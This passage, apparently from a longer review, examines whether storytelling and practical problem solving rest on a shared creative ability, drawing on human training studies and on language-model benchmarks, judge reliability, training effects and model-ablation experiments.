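Baer's poetry course had eight sessions. Someone who believes in a shared creative ability could reasonably object that such an ability takes years to develop, so a short course would improve it too little to detect. General intelligence seems to change this slowly. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of schooling raises IQ by one to five points, so a few weeks of lessons would change it too little to measure.

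Baer compares creativity training with exercise, noting that crunches strengthen the abdomen but not the biceps. But regular exercise can also strengthen the heart, which helps in almost every sport. Similarly, a study that tests only one other skill after brief creativity training could miss any broader benefit.

The objection therefore limits what short courses can show, but they are still informative. Baer's pupils improved at poetry by about 0.8 standard deviations in four weeks. If this came from improving an ability that matters equally for stories, their stories should have improved by about as much. Instead, most of what they learned helped mainly with poems. The experiment can't rule out a slower-growing ability that the course left unchanged.

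The objection also isn't evidence that such an ability exists. It is testable only if it predicts that long courses produce more transfer than short ones. Scott and colleagues found that longer courses tended to have larger effects, but this should happen even if practice improves only specific skills. Supporting the prediction requires evidence that the benefits of longer practice spread further, for example that a year of writing stories helps with repairs when a month doesn't. Comparing experienced novelists with other people wouldn't settle the question, because novelists choose to write and may have been different before they started.

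Small studies would miss modest transfer even if it happened quickly. Suppose a storytelling course improves stories by 0.30 standard deviations, and 40% of the gain carries over to practical problems, as it did from poems to stories in Baer's experiment. The effect on practical problems would be 0.12, and researchers would need about 2,200 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. If a year-long course improved stories by 0.80 and the same share carried over, about 300 people would be enough.

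## Language models tested on both kinds of task

Researchers can give every language model the same stories to write and the same problems to solve, which they have seldom managed with people. Two teams have done this on a large scale, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Hou and colleagues tested 17 models on eight tasks and concluded that a model's success in one domain rarely carries over to others. Beaty and colleagues tested 83 models on 67 datasets and found that a single factor explained 81.5% of the variation between models.

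### CreativityPrism: 17 models, eight tasks

CreativityPrism, the set of tests compiled by Hou and colleagues, has eight tasks in three domains. For creative writing, models wrote *New Yorker*-style stories from plots such as the one about the maternity ward, wrote stories of at most five sentences around three given words, such as "petrol", "diesel" and "pump", and continued the openings of books, poems and speeches. For divergent thinking, they listed uses for objects, named ten nouns as unrelated as possible, and answered questions such as what would happen if people lost the ability to sleep. For "logical reasoning", they had to solve programming problems without using some common techniques, and solve mathematical problems in a different way from the solutions supplied.

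Hou and colleagues calculated 17 scores, each measuring quality, novelty or diversity. Software calculated some of them, for example by running the code or by checking how much of a text consisted of phrases already on the web. Other language models assigned the rest. The researchers kept a model-assigned score only if people agreed at least moderately with one another about it and the model agreed with them well enough to replace one of them.

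Scores from the same domain correlated at 0.49 on average, and scores from different domains at 0.34. The difference is statistically significant but modest, and many of the scores were too imprecise to correlate strongly with anything. For example, each model wrote only 12 *New Yorker*-style stories, and 13 of the 17 models had at most one story that passed the test for an original theme.

Some novelty scores were even negatively related. Models whose short stories moved between more distant ideas from one sentence to the next tended to score lower for new techniques in their code (r = −0.25). Hou and colleagues point out a flaw in the code score that makes it hard to interpret this result as a trade-off between storytelling and problem solving. The score counts the techniques in a model's program that no human solution used, whether or not the program works. A nonsensical program contains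 none of the usual techniques, so it can get a perfect score for novelty. Weak models may therefore get high novelty scores because their programs fail. The mathematical task avoids this problem by counting a solution as new only if it is correct.

### AGC-Bench: 83 models, 67 datasets

Beaty and colleagues searched the research literature for creativity tests and turned 78 of them into a common format. Their main analysis uses 67, which they sorted into six domains.

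| Domain | Example of a task |
|---|---|
| Brainstorming | Name ten words that differ as much as possible |
| Problem solving | Open the jammed drawer with the objects listed |
| Science and technology | Suggest further research after reading parts of a paper |
| Story | Write a first-person narrative set in a photographic darkroom |
| Figurative language | Respond to a sentence such as "I wrestled with this decision for years" |
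| Humour | Write a witty observation about everyday life |

Each model answered up to 50 questions per dataset, normally with its reasoning mode (working through a problem at length before answering) turned off. Beaty and colleagues kept each test's original scoring method. Most tests score responses with a formula, such as a comparison with an answer key. For the others, two language models from a panel of three rated each response. The researchers then adjusted the ratings statistically because some raters were more lenient than others.

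They averaged each model's results within each of the six domains and looked for factors behind the averages. One factor explained 81.5% of the variation, and every domain correlated with it at 0.87 or more. In 95% of random datasets of the same size, the largest factor explained less than 26%. If six scores all correlate at r, the largest factor explains (1 + 5r) / 6 of their variation, so 81.5% corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.78 between domains.

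The factor still explained most of the variation when the researchers changed the analysis. It explained 81.4% when they left out stories, the largest domain with 20 datasets, and it hardly changed when they repeatedly drew 60 of the 83 models at random. It explained 73.6% when they used only tests scored by formula and 85.5% when they used only tests scored by judges. These checks show that no single domain or scoring method produced the factor, but not what the factor represents.

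Different models still led different domains. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall score, while Kimi K2.5 was best at problem solving but wasn't in the top five for anything else. This is compatible with a strong general factor. At a correlation of 0.78, the problem-solving scores of models with the same story score still have a standard deviation about 0.63 times that of the whole group (√(1 − 0.78²)). That spread is easily enough to reorder the leading models, whose overall scores are close together.

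### Closer than they look

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two teams correlated different things. Hou and colleagues correlated individual scores, such as the originality of a story's theme with the correctness of a mathematical solution. Beaty and colleagues correlated averages of many datasets, and averaging removes much of what is peculiar to one test.

Hou and colleagues also publish each model's average score in each domain, which allows the same comparison. Across the 17 models, creative writing correlates at 0.62 with logical reasoning and at 0.68 with divergent thinking, and logical reasoning and divergent thinking correlate at 0.65. A single factor would explain about 77% of the variation in these three scores, close to the 81.5% for the general factor in AGC-Bench. Although Hou and colleagues present their results as evidence of fragmentation, DeepSeek-V3 came first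 in all three domains, a more consistent lead than any model had in AGC-Bench.

Which figures are more useful depends on the question. The correlation between individual tasks shows how well one good story predicts that a model will solve one practical problem, such as opening a drawer. To find out whether models that are good at stories in general also tend to be good at solving problems in general, we need the averages. In both studies, the correlation between averages is much stronger than the correlation between individual tasks.

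### How different models produce a common factor

A strong correlation across models doesn't show that the same process inside a model produces both stories and solutions. Expensive cars tend to have better brakes and better stereos than cheap ones, so the quality of the two would correlate across a sample of cars even though they work by different mechanisms.

Models also differ in size and training. Beaty and colleagues tested models with as few as 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and others with at least 300 billion. Developers use different amounts and kinds of training text, and some do more to train a model to follow instructions. Any of these differences could improve storytelling and problem solving separately. If they explain 78% of the variation in each ability and the remaining variation is unrelated, the two abilities will correlate at 0.78, even if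 they depend on entirely separate parts of the model.

Among the 42 models with published sizes, parameter count correlated at 0.69 with overall creativity score. Some large models use only a small share of their parameters for each word, and when Beaty and colleagues counted only the parameters in use, the correlation fell to 0.37. Creativity scores correlated at 0.77 with scores on a broad index of general ability, so much of the difference in creativity between models on these tests goes along with how well they do other tasks.

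Hou and colleagues' data show how mixing unlike models can create a correlation. Their 17 models are seven large ones, usually used through a company's service, and ten smaller ones that researchers can run themselves. Across all 17, the correlation between writing and logical reasoning is 0.62, but the gap between the two groups accounts for all of this positive correlation. The large models average 0.50 for writing and 0.65 for reasoning, while the small ones average 0.32 and 0.41. If we measure each model against the average of its own group, the correlation for all 17 is −0.19. Within the groups, the correlation is 0.72 among the large models and −0.43 among the small ones.

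These groups are too small to establish a trade-off. With ten models, a correlation of −0.43 is compatible with true values from about −0.8 to 0.3. But some of the small models do have opposite strengths. OLMo2-13B scored 0.42 for writing and 0.28 for reasoning, while the much larger Llama 3.3-70B scored 0.27 and 0.53. Differences in training could have produced this pattern, which would be hard to explain if one ability determined both scores.

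Beaty and colleagues tested whether their factor is really reasoning ability. They gave the models 500 puzzles in which a string of letters changes according to a rule and the model must apply the same rule to another string. The puzzles use shuffled alphabets, so models can't rely on familiar sequences. When the researchers statistically removed differences in puzzle scores, the factor still explained 76.8% of the variation, down from 81.5%.

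This shows that the factor isn't simply whatever the puzzles measure, but it leaves much of general ability in place. The overall creativity score correlated with the puzzle score at 0.53. If each domain correlates with the puzzles at about 0.5, removing them should lower the average correlation between domains from 0.78 to about 0.71:

(0.78 − 0.5²) / (1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.71

That is almost exactly what happened, since 76.8% corresponds to an average correlation of 0.72. A control would have to correlate with every domain at about 0.88 (the square root of 0.78) to make the correlations disappear, and no single reasoning test is likely to do that. Knowledge, skill at following instructions and fluency in English could still contribute to the factor. A stronger test would compare models that are alike in size and training, or alter one model and see which abilities change.

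### People and models on the same five tasks

Beaty and colleagues also asked people and models to list uses for objects, suggest scientific ideas, work on design problems, complete metaphors and write short stories. After the researchers removed entries that didn't address the tasks, 201 people and 80 models remained.

Cronbach's alpha, a measure of the five tasks' internal consistency, was 0.42 for people and 0.64 for models, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.028). The researchers conclude that creativity is more general in models than in people.

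Because alpha depends on the number of tasks, it is easier to interpret as an average correlation. If k is the number of tasks and every task has equal weight after standardisation:

r = α / (k − (k − 1)α)

This gives an average correlation of 0.13 for people and 0.26 for models. Both are low, and the figure for people is similar to those in earlier studies where judges rated several products by each person. The alpha for the six domains in AGC-Bench was 0.96, which gives an average correlation of about 0.80, slightly higher than the estimate from the factor's share of the variation.

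| What the researchers compared | Number tested | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Five single tasks | 201 people | 0.13 |
| Five single tasks | 80 models | 0.26 |
| Single scores from different domains (Hou and colleagues) | 17 models | 0.34 |
| Averages for three domains (Hou and colleagues) | 17 models | 0.65 |
| Averages for six domains | 83 models | 0.80 |

The large gap between 0.26 and 0.80, both for models, could come almost entirely from pooling. AGC-Bench has about 11 datasets per domain. If all datasets correlate at r, whether or not they belong to the same domain, the averages of two groups of 11 will correlate at:

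11r / (1 + 10r)

The formula gives 0.79 for r = 0.26 and 0.62 for the 0.13 found in people. At 0.62, one factor would explain about 68% of the variation between people in six domains, so a psychologist who gave everyone 67 tests might also report a strong general factor. This is only a rough estimate, because tasks usually correlate more strongly within a domain than between domains, which would lower the correlations between domain averages.

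The scoring also changed, so it is hard to say how much of the gap is due to pooling. For the five shared tasks, software scored novelty and diversity by measuring distances in meaning between pieces of text, with an adjustment for length. Many of the 67 datasets are scored for correct answers instead, and generally capable models do better on those. Changing the test moved some models a long way in the rankings. Although the two rankings correlated at 0.56, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 14th in AGC-Bench to last of 80 on the five tasks, while Ministral 8B, a small model, rose from 69th to third.

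The smaller gap, between people and models, may also have more than one cause. A single task may measure people less reliably than models. If, for illustration, each task had a reliability of 0.4 for people and 0.8 for models, a true correlation of 0.325 in both groups would appear as 0.13 in people and 0.26 in models, even though creativity was equally general in both. The models also differed in size and training, which would raise their correlations but has no close equivalent among people.

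Alpha combines all five tasks, so it can't show how strongly short stories and design problems were related. These two tasks come closest to storytelling and practical ingenuity, although the design score measures distance in meaning, not whether a design would work.

### Telling a model to be creative

Beaty and colleagues also used the five shared tasks in two experiments. In one, they told 18 models either to "be creative" or to "be effective", and the instruction to be creative raised scores by 1.40 standardised units. In the other, they turned the reasoning mode of ten models on or off, and reasoning raised scores by 0.34 units.

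These values are the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes across models, so they partly measure how consistent the effect was. A small gain that nearly every model shares can produce a large value. If the changes follow a normal distribution, 1.40 means about 92% of models improved, and 0.34 means about 63% did. With only ten models, 0.34 isn't statistically distinguishable from no effect.

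Beaty and colleagues take the contrast as evidence that their tests measure creativity and not reasoning. They ran the experiments on five tasks and didn't repeat them on all 67 datasets, so the contrast is better evidence about the scoring of those five tasks than about the full collection. Software scored the responses for novelty and diversity, which a model told to be creative would try to increase. Reasoning might help more with a practical problem, where a model has to work out whether each step is possible. Although 99.4% of the responses passed a validity check, the designs might not have worked.

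The experiments also don't show that the five tasks depend on one ability, because an instruction can improve several separate skills at once, as Baer's varied exercises can.

### Original answers that repeat

Naming unrelated words is a popular test of creativity in models because software can score it in a fraction of a second. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, checked whether such tests predict performance on other creative tasks. They gave 55 models four word-association tests, including the ten-noun task and Mednick's Remote Associates Test, and compared the results with scores on seven benchmarks. These benchmarks covered creative writing, scientific ideas, combining unrelated concepts, and variety of output, or how much a model's answers differ when it gets the same question repeatedly.

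The ten-noun task predicted creative writing fairly well, with correlations of 0.49, 0.61 and 0.76 on three benchmarks. The relationship remained after the researchers removed differences in general knowledge from the writing scores. The Remote Associates Test also correlated with writing (0.44 to 0.62), but after the same adjustment its correlations fell to between 0.08 and 0.28 and were no longer significant. The test therefore seems to measure mostly general ability in models.

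None of the four tests significantly predicted how varied a model's output was. Schapiro and colleagues call this pattern "jagged creativity", in which a model can give a very original answer but keeps giving much the same one. GPT-5.4 scored best at naming unrelated words, yet it included "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. Claude Sonnet 4.6 included "justice" in all 40. In five pairs of models, the versions further trained to follow instructions scored higher than the originals (81.4 against 77.4) but used fewer different words over 40 lists (97 on average, against 296).

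A high score on the ten-noun task may not require much creativity. Schapiro and colleagues wrote a simple program that picks words by their distance from one another, and it scored 94.1, compared with averages of 78.4 for people and 81.1 for models.

The evidence that variety is a separate ability is weaker than the word "jagged" suggests. Only 25 to 27 models had scores for variety, and the ten-noun task had a correlation of 0.30 with one measure of it. With so few models, the true relationship could be anything from slightly negative to strongly positive.

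Variety matters for practical ingenuity because first attempts often fail. If lifting one side of a stuck drawer doesn't free it, a model that keeps suggesting the same thing is of little help. On one of the two variety benchmarks, models with more general knowledge tended to give less varied responses, with a correlation of −0.59. On the most popular writing benchmark, where users choose between responses, the correlation between knowledge and writing was 0.87. A collection of tests that included many measures of variety might therefore have a weaker general factor than AGC-Bench.

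The 0.87 correlation also makes it hard to measure creative writing separately from general ability. Even a test that predicted the users' preferences perfectly would correlate at only √(1 − 0.87²), or about 0.49, with the part of those preferences that general knowledge doesn't explain. Schapiro and colleagues did not include practical problems like the drawer.

### Can software judge creativity?

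Automatic scoring makes tests of this size affordable, but it can distort the measured relationship between two abilities. Random errors make the abilities look less related than they are, while a judge that scores both and favours a particular style, such as long and polished answers, makes them look more related. This bias may be one reason the factor in AGC-Bench explained more of the variation in judged tests than in those scored by formula.

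In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared four automatic measures of creativity on plots, practical problems and research papers. For practical problems, they took 573 unconventional solutions from the collection that includes the drawer, and had language models write conventional solutions to similar problems. They treated plots written by people as creative and plots written by models as uncreative, which is a crude division because people also write dull plots.

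One of the measures, the Creativity Index, gives higher scores to texts with fewer phrases that already appear on the web. It separated the two kinds of plot (0.72 against 0.53) but not the two kinds of solution (0.76 against 0.75). This makes sense because a new solution can be described in ordinary words, such as "use the bottle to roll the dough". A researcher who used the index for both tasks could wrongly conclude that storytelling and practical ingenuity are unrelated, when the index only works for storytelling.

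The best language-model judge did somewhat better, giving unconventional solutions 3.02 out of 5 and conventional ones 2.60. But it was unstable. When Lu and colleagues asked whether a solution was "unconventional" instead of "conventional", about 20% of the judgments contradicted the earlier ones. Judges gave consistent answers across three runs only 40% of the time.

Judges may also favour writing by other models. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had people and one language model rate 100 stories by people and 100 by models, without telling them who had written which. The human raters gave the two groups similar creativity scores (3.16 and 3.27 out of 5). The model judge gave the human stories 4.90 on average and every model-written story a 5, so its scores could not have been used to rank the models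 that wrote them. Even among the human stories, its creativity ratings agreed only weakly with people's (a rank correlation of 0.23), and its surprise ratings didn't agree at all (0.01).

These results do not discredit all automatic judging, since Tutone and colleagues tested only one judge. The AGC-Bench panel had several judges and more detailed scoring rules. Beaty and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the panel, and its ratings of 718 stories from another study correlated at 0.65 with people's ratings. Agreement among the panel's judges ranged from 0.30 for witty observations to 0.88 for one set of stories, so the stories in AGC-Bench may have more reliable scores than some of the shorter tasks.

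Whether people or models appear more creative can still depend on the scoring method. On the five shared tasks, the best person scored slightly higher than the best model for novelty and diversity (0.65 against 0.53). When Beaty and colleagues rescored the same responses with the model they had trained, people averaged 22.1 out of 50 and models averaged 33.5. Warning the scoring model about bias towards models' writing reduced the gap from 11.4 points to 7.4.

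### Practical problems answered in words

Nearly all the practical problems in these studies, like the drawer problem, are answered in writing, and nobody tries out the answers. Hou and colleagues left out inventive design because they knew of no reliable way to score it automatically. Beaty and colleagues' collection includes 11 datasets that involve images, but they did not use these in the analysis that produced the general factor.

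Programming is the main exception, because Hou and colleagues ran the models' code. A program that fails is as clear a result as a drawer that stays shut, but programming requires none of the knowledge of materials and forces needed to open the drawer.

Written answers probably make storytelling and practical ingenuity look more alike in models than they are. A model that writes clearly and keeps track of a sequence of events has an advantage in both telling a story and describing a repair. The description can be convincing even when the repair is impossible. A judge with no experience of handling objects may miss an error about how metal bends, but the error would matter as soon as someone tried the repair.

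Researchers could test this without building a new benchmark by taking a few hundred of the models' solutions, gathering the objects listed in each problem and trying the solutions out. They could then compare each model's number of working solutions with people's ratings of its stories, using models of similar size and training.

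## What changing a language model does to each ability

Storytelling and problem solving may correlate across models only because larger and better-trained models do most things better. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing one model and testing it before and after. If training a model to solve problems also improves its stories, the training carries over. If disabling part of a model harms both its stories and its solutions, both abilities depend on that part. A model that does well on both kinds of task is enough to show that one network can do both.

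### Fiction in blind comparisons

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared 28 writers, nearly all from leading American graduate writing programmes, with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Writers and models imitated 50 acclaimed authors, such as Alice Munro and Haruki Murakami, in passages of 200 to 450 words. Each received twenty extracts from the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of the passage to be written. The writers then judged pairs of passages, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. Three writers judged each pair, none judged their own work, and the majority decided.

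The human passage won in 82.7% of the pairs. Chakrabarty and Dhillon then trained GPT-4o further on the complete works of 30 living authors, one author at a time. They split the books into passages, had a model summarise each one, and trained GPT-4o to turn the summaries back into the original text. The writers preferred the newly trained model's passage in 62% of 90 pairs. If the pairs were independent, the true figure could be between about 52% and 72%. The 131 ordinary readers in the study preferred the models' writing both with and without the extra training.

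This is good evidence about prose but weak evidence about plot, because the summaries supplied the events. It's as if the models had been told what happens in the maternity-ward story and only had to describe the night well. The human writers were also imitating someone else, which may not bring out their best work.

Other researchers have used complete stories. In a study described in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by AI. The preprint, *Bot or not*, reports that readers found the AI's writing better and more absorbing, but gave any story higher ratings if they believed a person had written it. With so many readers, the ratings of these six stories are precise, but three stories are a very small sample of what either people or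 models can write. The fantasy author Mark Lawrence's informal test, described in PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*, also used a small sample, eight stories of about 350 words. Readers preferred the AI's stories to those by award-winning authors.

The 200 stories in the study by Tutone and colleagues are a better sample. People rated them on 11 qualities. Only the ratings for authenticity and elaboration differed significantly, and the models' stories scored higher on both.

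There is less evidence from professional readers of longer forms. In *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026), a screenwriter preferred a model's script to the human original in 9 of 15 pairs. Choosing at random would favor the model at least nine times in about 30% of such tests. Literary prizes are even harder to interpret. Yu notes in *Award-Winning AI Literature* that three of the four winners in the general division of Japan's 2026 Hoshi award had used AI, but one of them apparently used it only to name a fictional disease.

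Models can write well but still produce similar texts. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that leading models can often identify which company's model wrote a short story, news article or opinion piece. The test covered 34 models from 11 companies. For example, the models that identified the texts associated Google's Gemini with clichés and invented quotations. The same models can identify well-known human authors, so a recognisable style isn't a fault in itself. But a person who asks one model for many stories may get less variety than a comparison of single stories would suggest.

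### Improvised repairs, puzzles and inventions

When Tian and colleagues introduced their collection of problems like the jammed drawer, GPT-4 often proposed physically impossible actions. Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, gave 300 of these problems to later models and some older ones. A panel of language-model judges decided whether each solution was feasible, safe and effective. GPT-4o did best, with 82% of its solutions judged feasible and 86% safe, but only 21% effective.

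The panel's verdicts were about as reliable as one person's. On 50 solutions that five people had also judged, the panel agreed with the majority 84.7% of the time, and the individuals did so 80.0% to 84.7% of the time. Nobody tried the solutions out. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its 21% is a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can do.

*CRESOWLVE* (Ismayilzada, Cuomao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 2,061 creative puzzles from *What? Where? When?*, a Russian quiz show in which a team of six has a minute to agree on an answer. Solving them requires both general knowledge and an unexpected connection between facts. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that some of the models solved, as judged by a model that had the official answers and explanations.

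| Model | English version | Russian version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 25% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 21% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 53% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 68% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 76% | 86% |

The best model solved about three-quarters of the puzzles in English, although Ismayilzada and colleagues call them highly challenging. Developers have released stronger models since. The Russian scores may be too high, because the researchers found signs that Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised some of the original puzzles. They didn't test people under the same conditions. At least one expert team had solved each puzzle on the show, but we don't know how many an average team would solve.

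The researchers compared these puzzles with questions from the same show that mostly required factual knowledge. When they matched the two sets for difficulty, models scored between 6 and 17 percentage points lower on the creative puzzles in English. The most common errors included missing the intended connection and misreading a clue, while models rarely invented facts. This suggests that the puzzles test some ability beyond knowledge. That ability may well help with the drawer, where the solver has to connect an ice cube tray with a sagging rail, but the puzzles involve no materials and nearly all have one accepted answer.

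The clearest examples of inventions that work come from software, because a computer can test each idea. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, Gemini models propose changes to a program, and automatic tests run each new version and keep the best ones. One result was a better rule for assigning jobs to the machines in Google's data centres, which recovered about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Another was a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs.

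These solutions are new and they work, so they meet the definition of practical ingenuity. But much of their success comes from tests that can discard thousands of failed attempts with little effort. Someone with one desk and twelve household objects can't search this way.

The evidence is strong that one network can produce both stories and practical solutions. AlphaEvolve used general-purpose models that also write fiction. GPT-4o scored highest for improvised repairs in the study by Tan and colleagues, and it was one of the three models whose passages ordinary readers preferred to those of trained writers. But the versions of GPT-4o that the expert judges preferred had extra training on novels. Chakrabarty and Dhillon studied only writing, so their experiment can't show whether this training made GPT-4o better or worse at solving problems.

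### Training on preferences and on checkable answers

Developers usually train a model further in two ways after it has learned to predict text. In preference training, people or other models choose the better of two responses to the same request, and developers make the model more likely to give responses like the chosen ones. In training on checkable answers, the model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, a program checks the results, and developers make successful attempts more likely. No program can check whether a story is good, so developers rely more on preference training for fiction.

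Both methods commonly include a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If training worked perfectly, the probability of each response would change as follows:

new probability = old probability × e^(reward / β) / constant

The number β sets the strength of the penalty, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Under a common definition of reward in preference training, a response that scores one point higher than another wins 73% of comparisons between them. Suppose a model is equally likely to use either of two openings for a story, and readers prefer the first 73% of the time. If β is 0.25, training multiplies the odds of the first opening by e^(1/0.25), or about 55, so the trained model uses it about 98% of the time. A mild preference can therefore remove most of a model's variety.

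In theory, training a model on problems with checkable answers should narrow its range of solutions less. Two different correct solutions earn the same reward, so training doesn't make the model favor one over the other. In practice, the model learns from a limited number of attempts, so a rare correct solution may never come up and be rewarded.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) compares stories from successive stages of training in two families of models. At each stage, a model wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, such as one about the last phone call ever made. Further training made the writing more predictable, but it did little to make the models favor predictable stories when they judged the other family's work. The loss of variety may therefore be a side effect of training, as in the example of the two openings, rather than the result of a learned preference. Predictable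 stories aren't necessarily worse, and ten prompts are a small sample.

Training on checkable answers can also reduce variety in problem solving. Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that this training helped models solve more problems on the first attempt. But when the trained and original models could each make many attempts, the original models solved more. The training had mostly made models more reliable at finding solutions that the original models could already find.

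These studies show how training affects the ability it targets, but the evidence on whether the effect carries over to the other ability is weaker. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model in 2025 after training it heavily on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. The company reported that R1 did well at creative writing but was worse at complex role-playing than V3, a general model built on the same base. R1 was also trained on writing examples and preferences, so the problems with checkable answers may not have caused either result. R1-Zero, an experimental version trained without those additions, is a closer test. It reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed several languages.

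Comparisons between related models give mixed results even for problem solving. Tan and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B and a version of it trained on R1's worked solutions. The share of feasible repairs rose from 45% to 58%, but the researchers didn't test these two models on stories. Ismayilzada and colleagues tested two versions of Qwen3-235B, one trained to reason at length before answering. Both solved 20.8% of the English puzzles. The researchers had told the version without this training to reason step by step, which may have removed the difference.

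Tan and colleagues also tested one model, Qwen3 32B, on stories and repairs with its reasoning mode on and off. For the stories, the model had to write several paragraphs leading from a given first sentence to a given last one. The scores in the table run from 0 to 1.

| Judged quality | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Repair is feasible | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Repair is effective | 0.08 | 0.12 |
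| Story is coherent | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Story is realistic | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Story completes the plot | 0.35 | 0.52 |

Reasoning helped the model reach both a feasible repair and the required ending. This makes sense because both tasks require finding steps that lead to a fixed goal. One of Wirtz's writers did the same when rereading a draft to work out how to reach the ending. The judges didn't score the stories for originality, though, and reasoning slightly lowered the model's overall score for research ideas, from 0.51 to 0.47.

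This result doesn't show that training carries over from one ability to the other, because turning on the reasoning mode doesn't change what the model has learned. Making notes can help someone with both an essay and a tax return, but practising essays won't improve their tax returns. To test for transfer, researchers would have to train copies of one model differently and compare them on both tasks. None of the comparisons above does this, so whether training in one ability improves the other is still unknown for both models and people.

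### Model size and the range of ideas

Making a model larger is another way to change it. Tan and colleagues found that larger models produced better repairs but didn't consider a wider range of ideas. To measure range, they had each model propose ten possible next steps at every stage of a solution. Software grouped the steps that meant the same thing, and the researchers calculated the semantic entropy:

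H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is group i's share of the probability. H ranges from 0, when all ten proposals mean the same thing, to ln 10 (about 2.30), when all ten differ and are equally likely. The measure agreed moderately well with people's judgments of which model produced the broader ideas.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Feasible repairs | Overall repair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 2.19 | 20% | 0.22 |
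| Vicuna 33B | 2.17 | 26% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.13 | 25% | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.08 | 66% | 0.51 |

The larger Llama model has about 50 times as many parameters as the smaller one and produced far more feasible repairs, yet its semantic entropy, a measure of the range of its ideas, was slightly lower. Tan and colleagues suggest that developers' emphasis on correct answers may limit variety. They also found that semantic entropy correlated only weakly with the quality of solutions.

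However, the measure leaves little room for improvement. Raising e to the power of H gives the number of equally likely ideas that would produce the same score. For the two Llama models this is 8.4 and 8.0, assuming the researchers used natural logarithms as in the formula above. A larger model can't score much higher than a small one that already proposes more than eight different steps out of ten. It might have shown more variety if the researchers had asked for 100.

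Semantic entropy also counts impossible steps the same as sensible ones. As a rough illustration, if the share of feasible repairs also applied to individual steps, the smaller Llama model would have about two feasible ideas at each stage (8.4 × 0.25) and the larger one about five (8.0 × 0.66). The larger model would then have the wider range of useful ideas for someone trying to open a drawer.

The finding also applies mainly to practical problems. Tan and colleagues tested only three models on stories, and the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, had the narrowest range of ideas. Its semantic entropy was 1.89, equivalent to about 6.6 ideas, compared with 2.17 for GPT-4o and 2.19 for Qwen3 32B. These models differ in much more than size, so the results don't show that larger models have more varied ideas for stories, but they don't support the opposite view either.

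The best model also depended on the task. For repairs, GPT-4o scored higher overall than Qwen3 32B with reasoning (0.63 against 0.52), but for stories it scored lower (0.33 against 0.48). General improvements in models evidently don't raise both abilities equally.

### Disabling parts of a model

Researchers can look for mechanisms that different abilities share by disabling parts of a model, much as neuropsychologists study the effects of brain injuries. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (Glazer, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) did this with two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Both process text in layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from other words, and a larger block that then processes each word separately. These components add their output to a running representation of the text, which the model uses to choose the next word.

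To disable a component, the researchers replaced its output with its average output, so that it no longer responded to the particular text. They disabled every attention head and every quarter of the larger blocks, one at a time. They used quarters because disabling a whole block did too much damage. They then measured how much the model's scores fell on two story tests. In the first, the three-word story task from CreativityPrism, software scored how much the meaning changed from one sentence to the next. In the second, the model revised a story to meet up to 39 requirements, and GPT-4 judged the result. The researchers selected the ten components in each model whose loss lowered the scores most.

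Next they gave the models 2,000 factual questions from each of two collections. Disabling some of the ten components improved accuracy clearly more than disabling randomly chosen components did. Llama, for example, had named Venus as the planet with the largest volcano in the solar system. With one attention head disabled, it correctly answered Mars.

So some of the components that help these models write stories also contribute to false answers. This is plausible, since a storyteller has to invent convincing details, which someone answering a factual question must not do. But Glazer and colleagues report results only for those of the ten components that beat the random ones, so the finding may not apply to the other components involved in storytelling.

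The researchers also used a method called steering, which changes a model's behaviour without disabling any part of it. They recorded a model's internal activity while it wrote creative stories and ordinary ones, and calculated the average difference. Adding this difference to the model's activity pushes it towards creative writing, and subtracting it pushes the other way. Between the strongest subtraction and the strongest addition, factual accuracy fell from 50.0% to 33.8% in one model and from 54.2% to 44.0% in the other, while the scores for surprising stories rose.

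The trade-off was uneven. At two of the intermediate settings, one model's accuracy was about seven points below normal, but its stories were no more surprising than usual. Some of the errors may therefore have come from disturbing the model rather than making it more creative.

Steering also affected other creative tasks, even though the researchers had derived the difference from stories alone. Llama's score for listing unusual uses of objects rose from 19.3 to 28.6, and Qwen's score for naming unrelated words rose from 68.1 to 73.7. Qwen's score for object uses rose only slightly, and Llama's score for unrelated words hardly changed. Steering away from creative writing lowered all four scores. This is fairly good evidence that storytelling and divergent thinking share some mechanisms in these two models.

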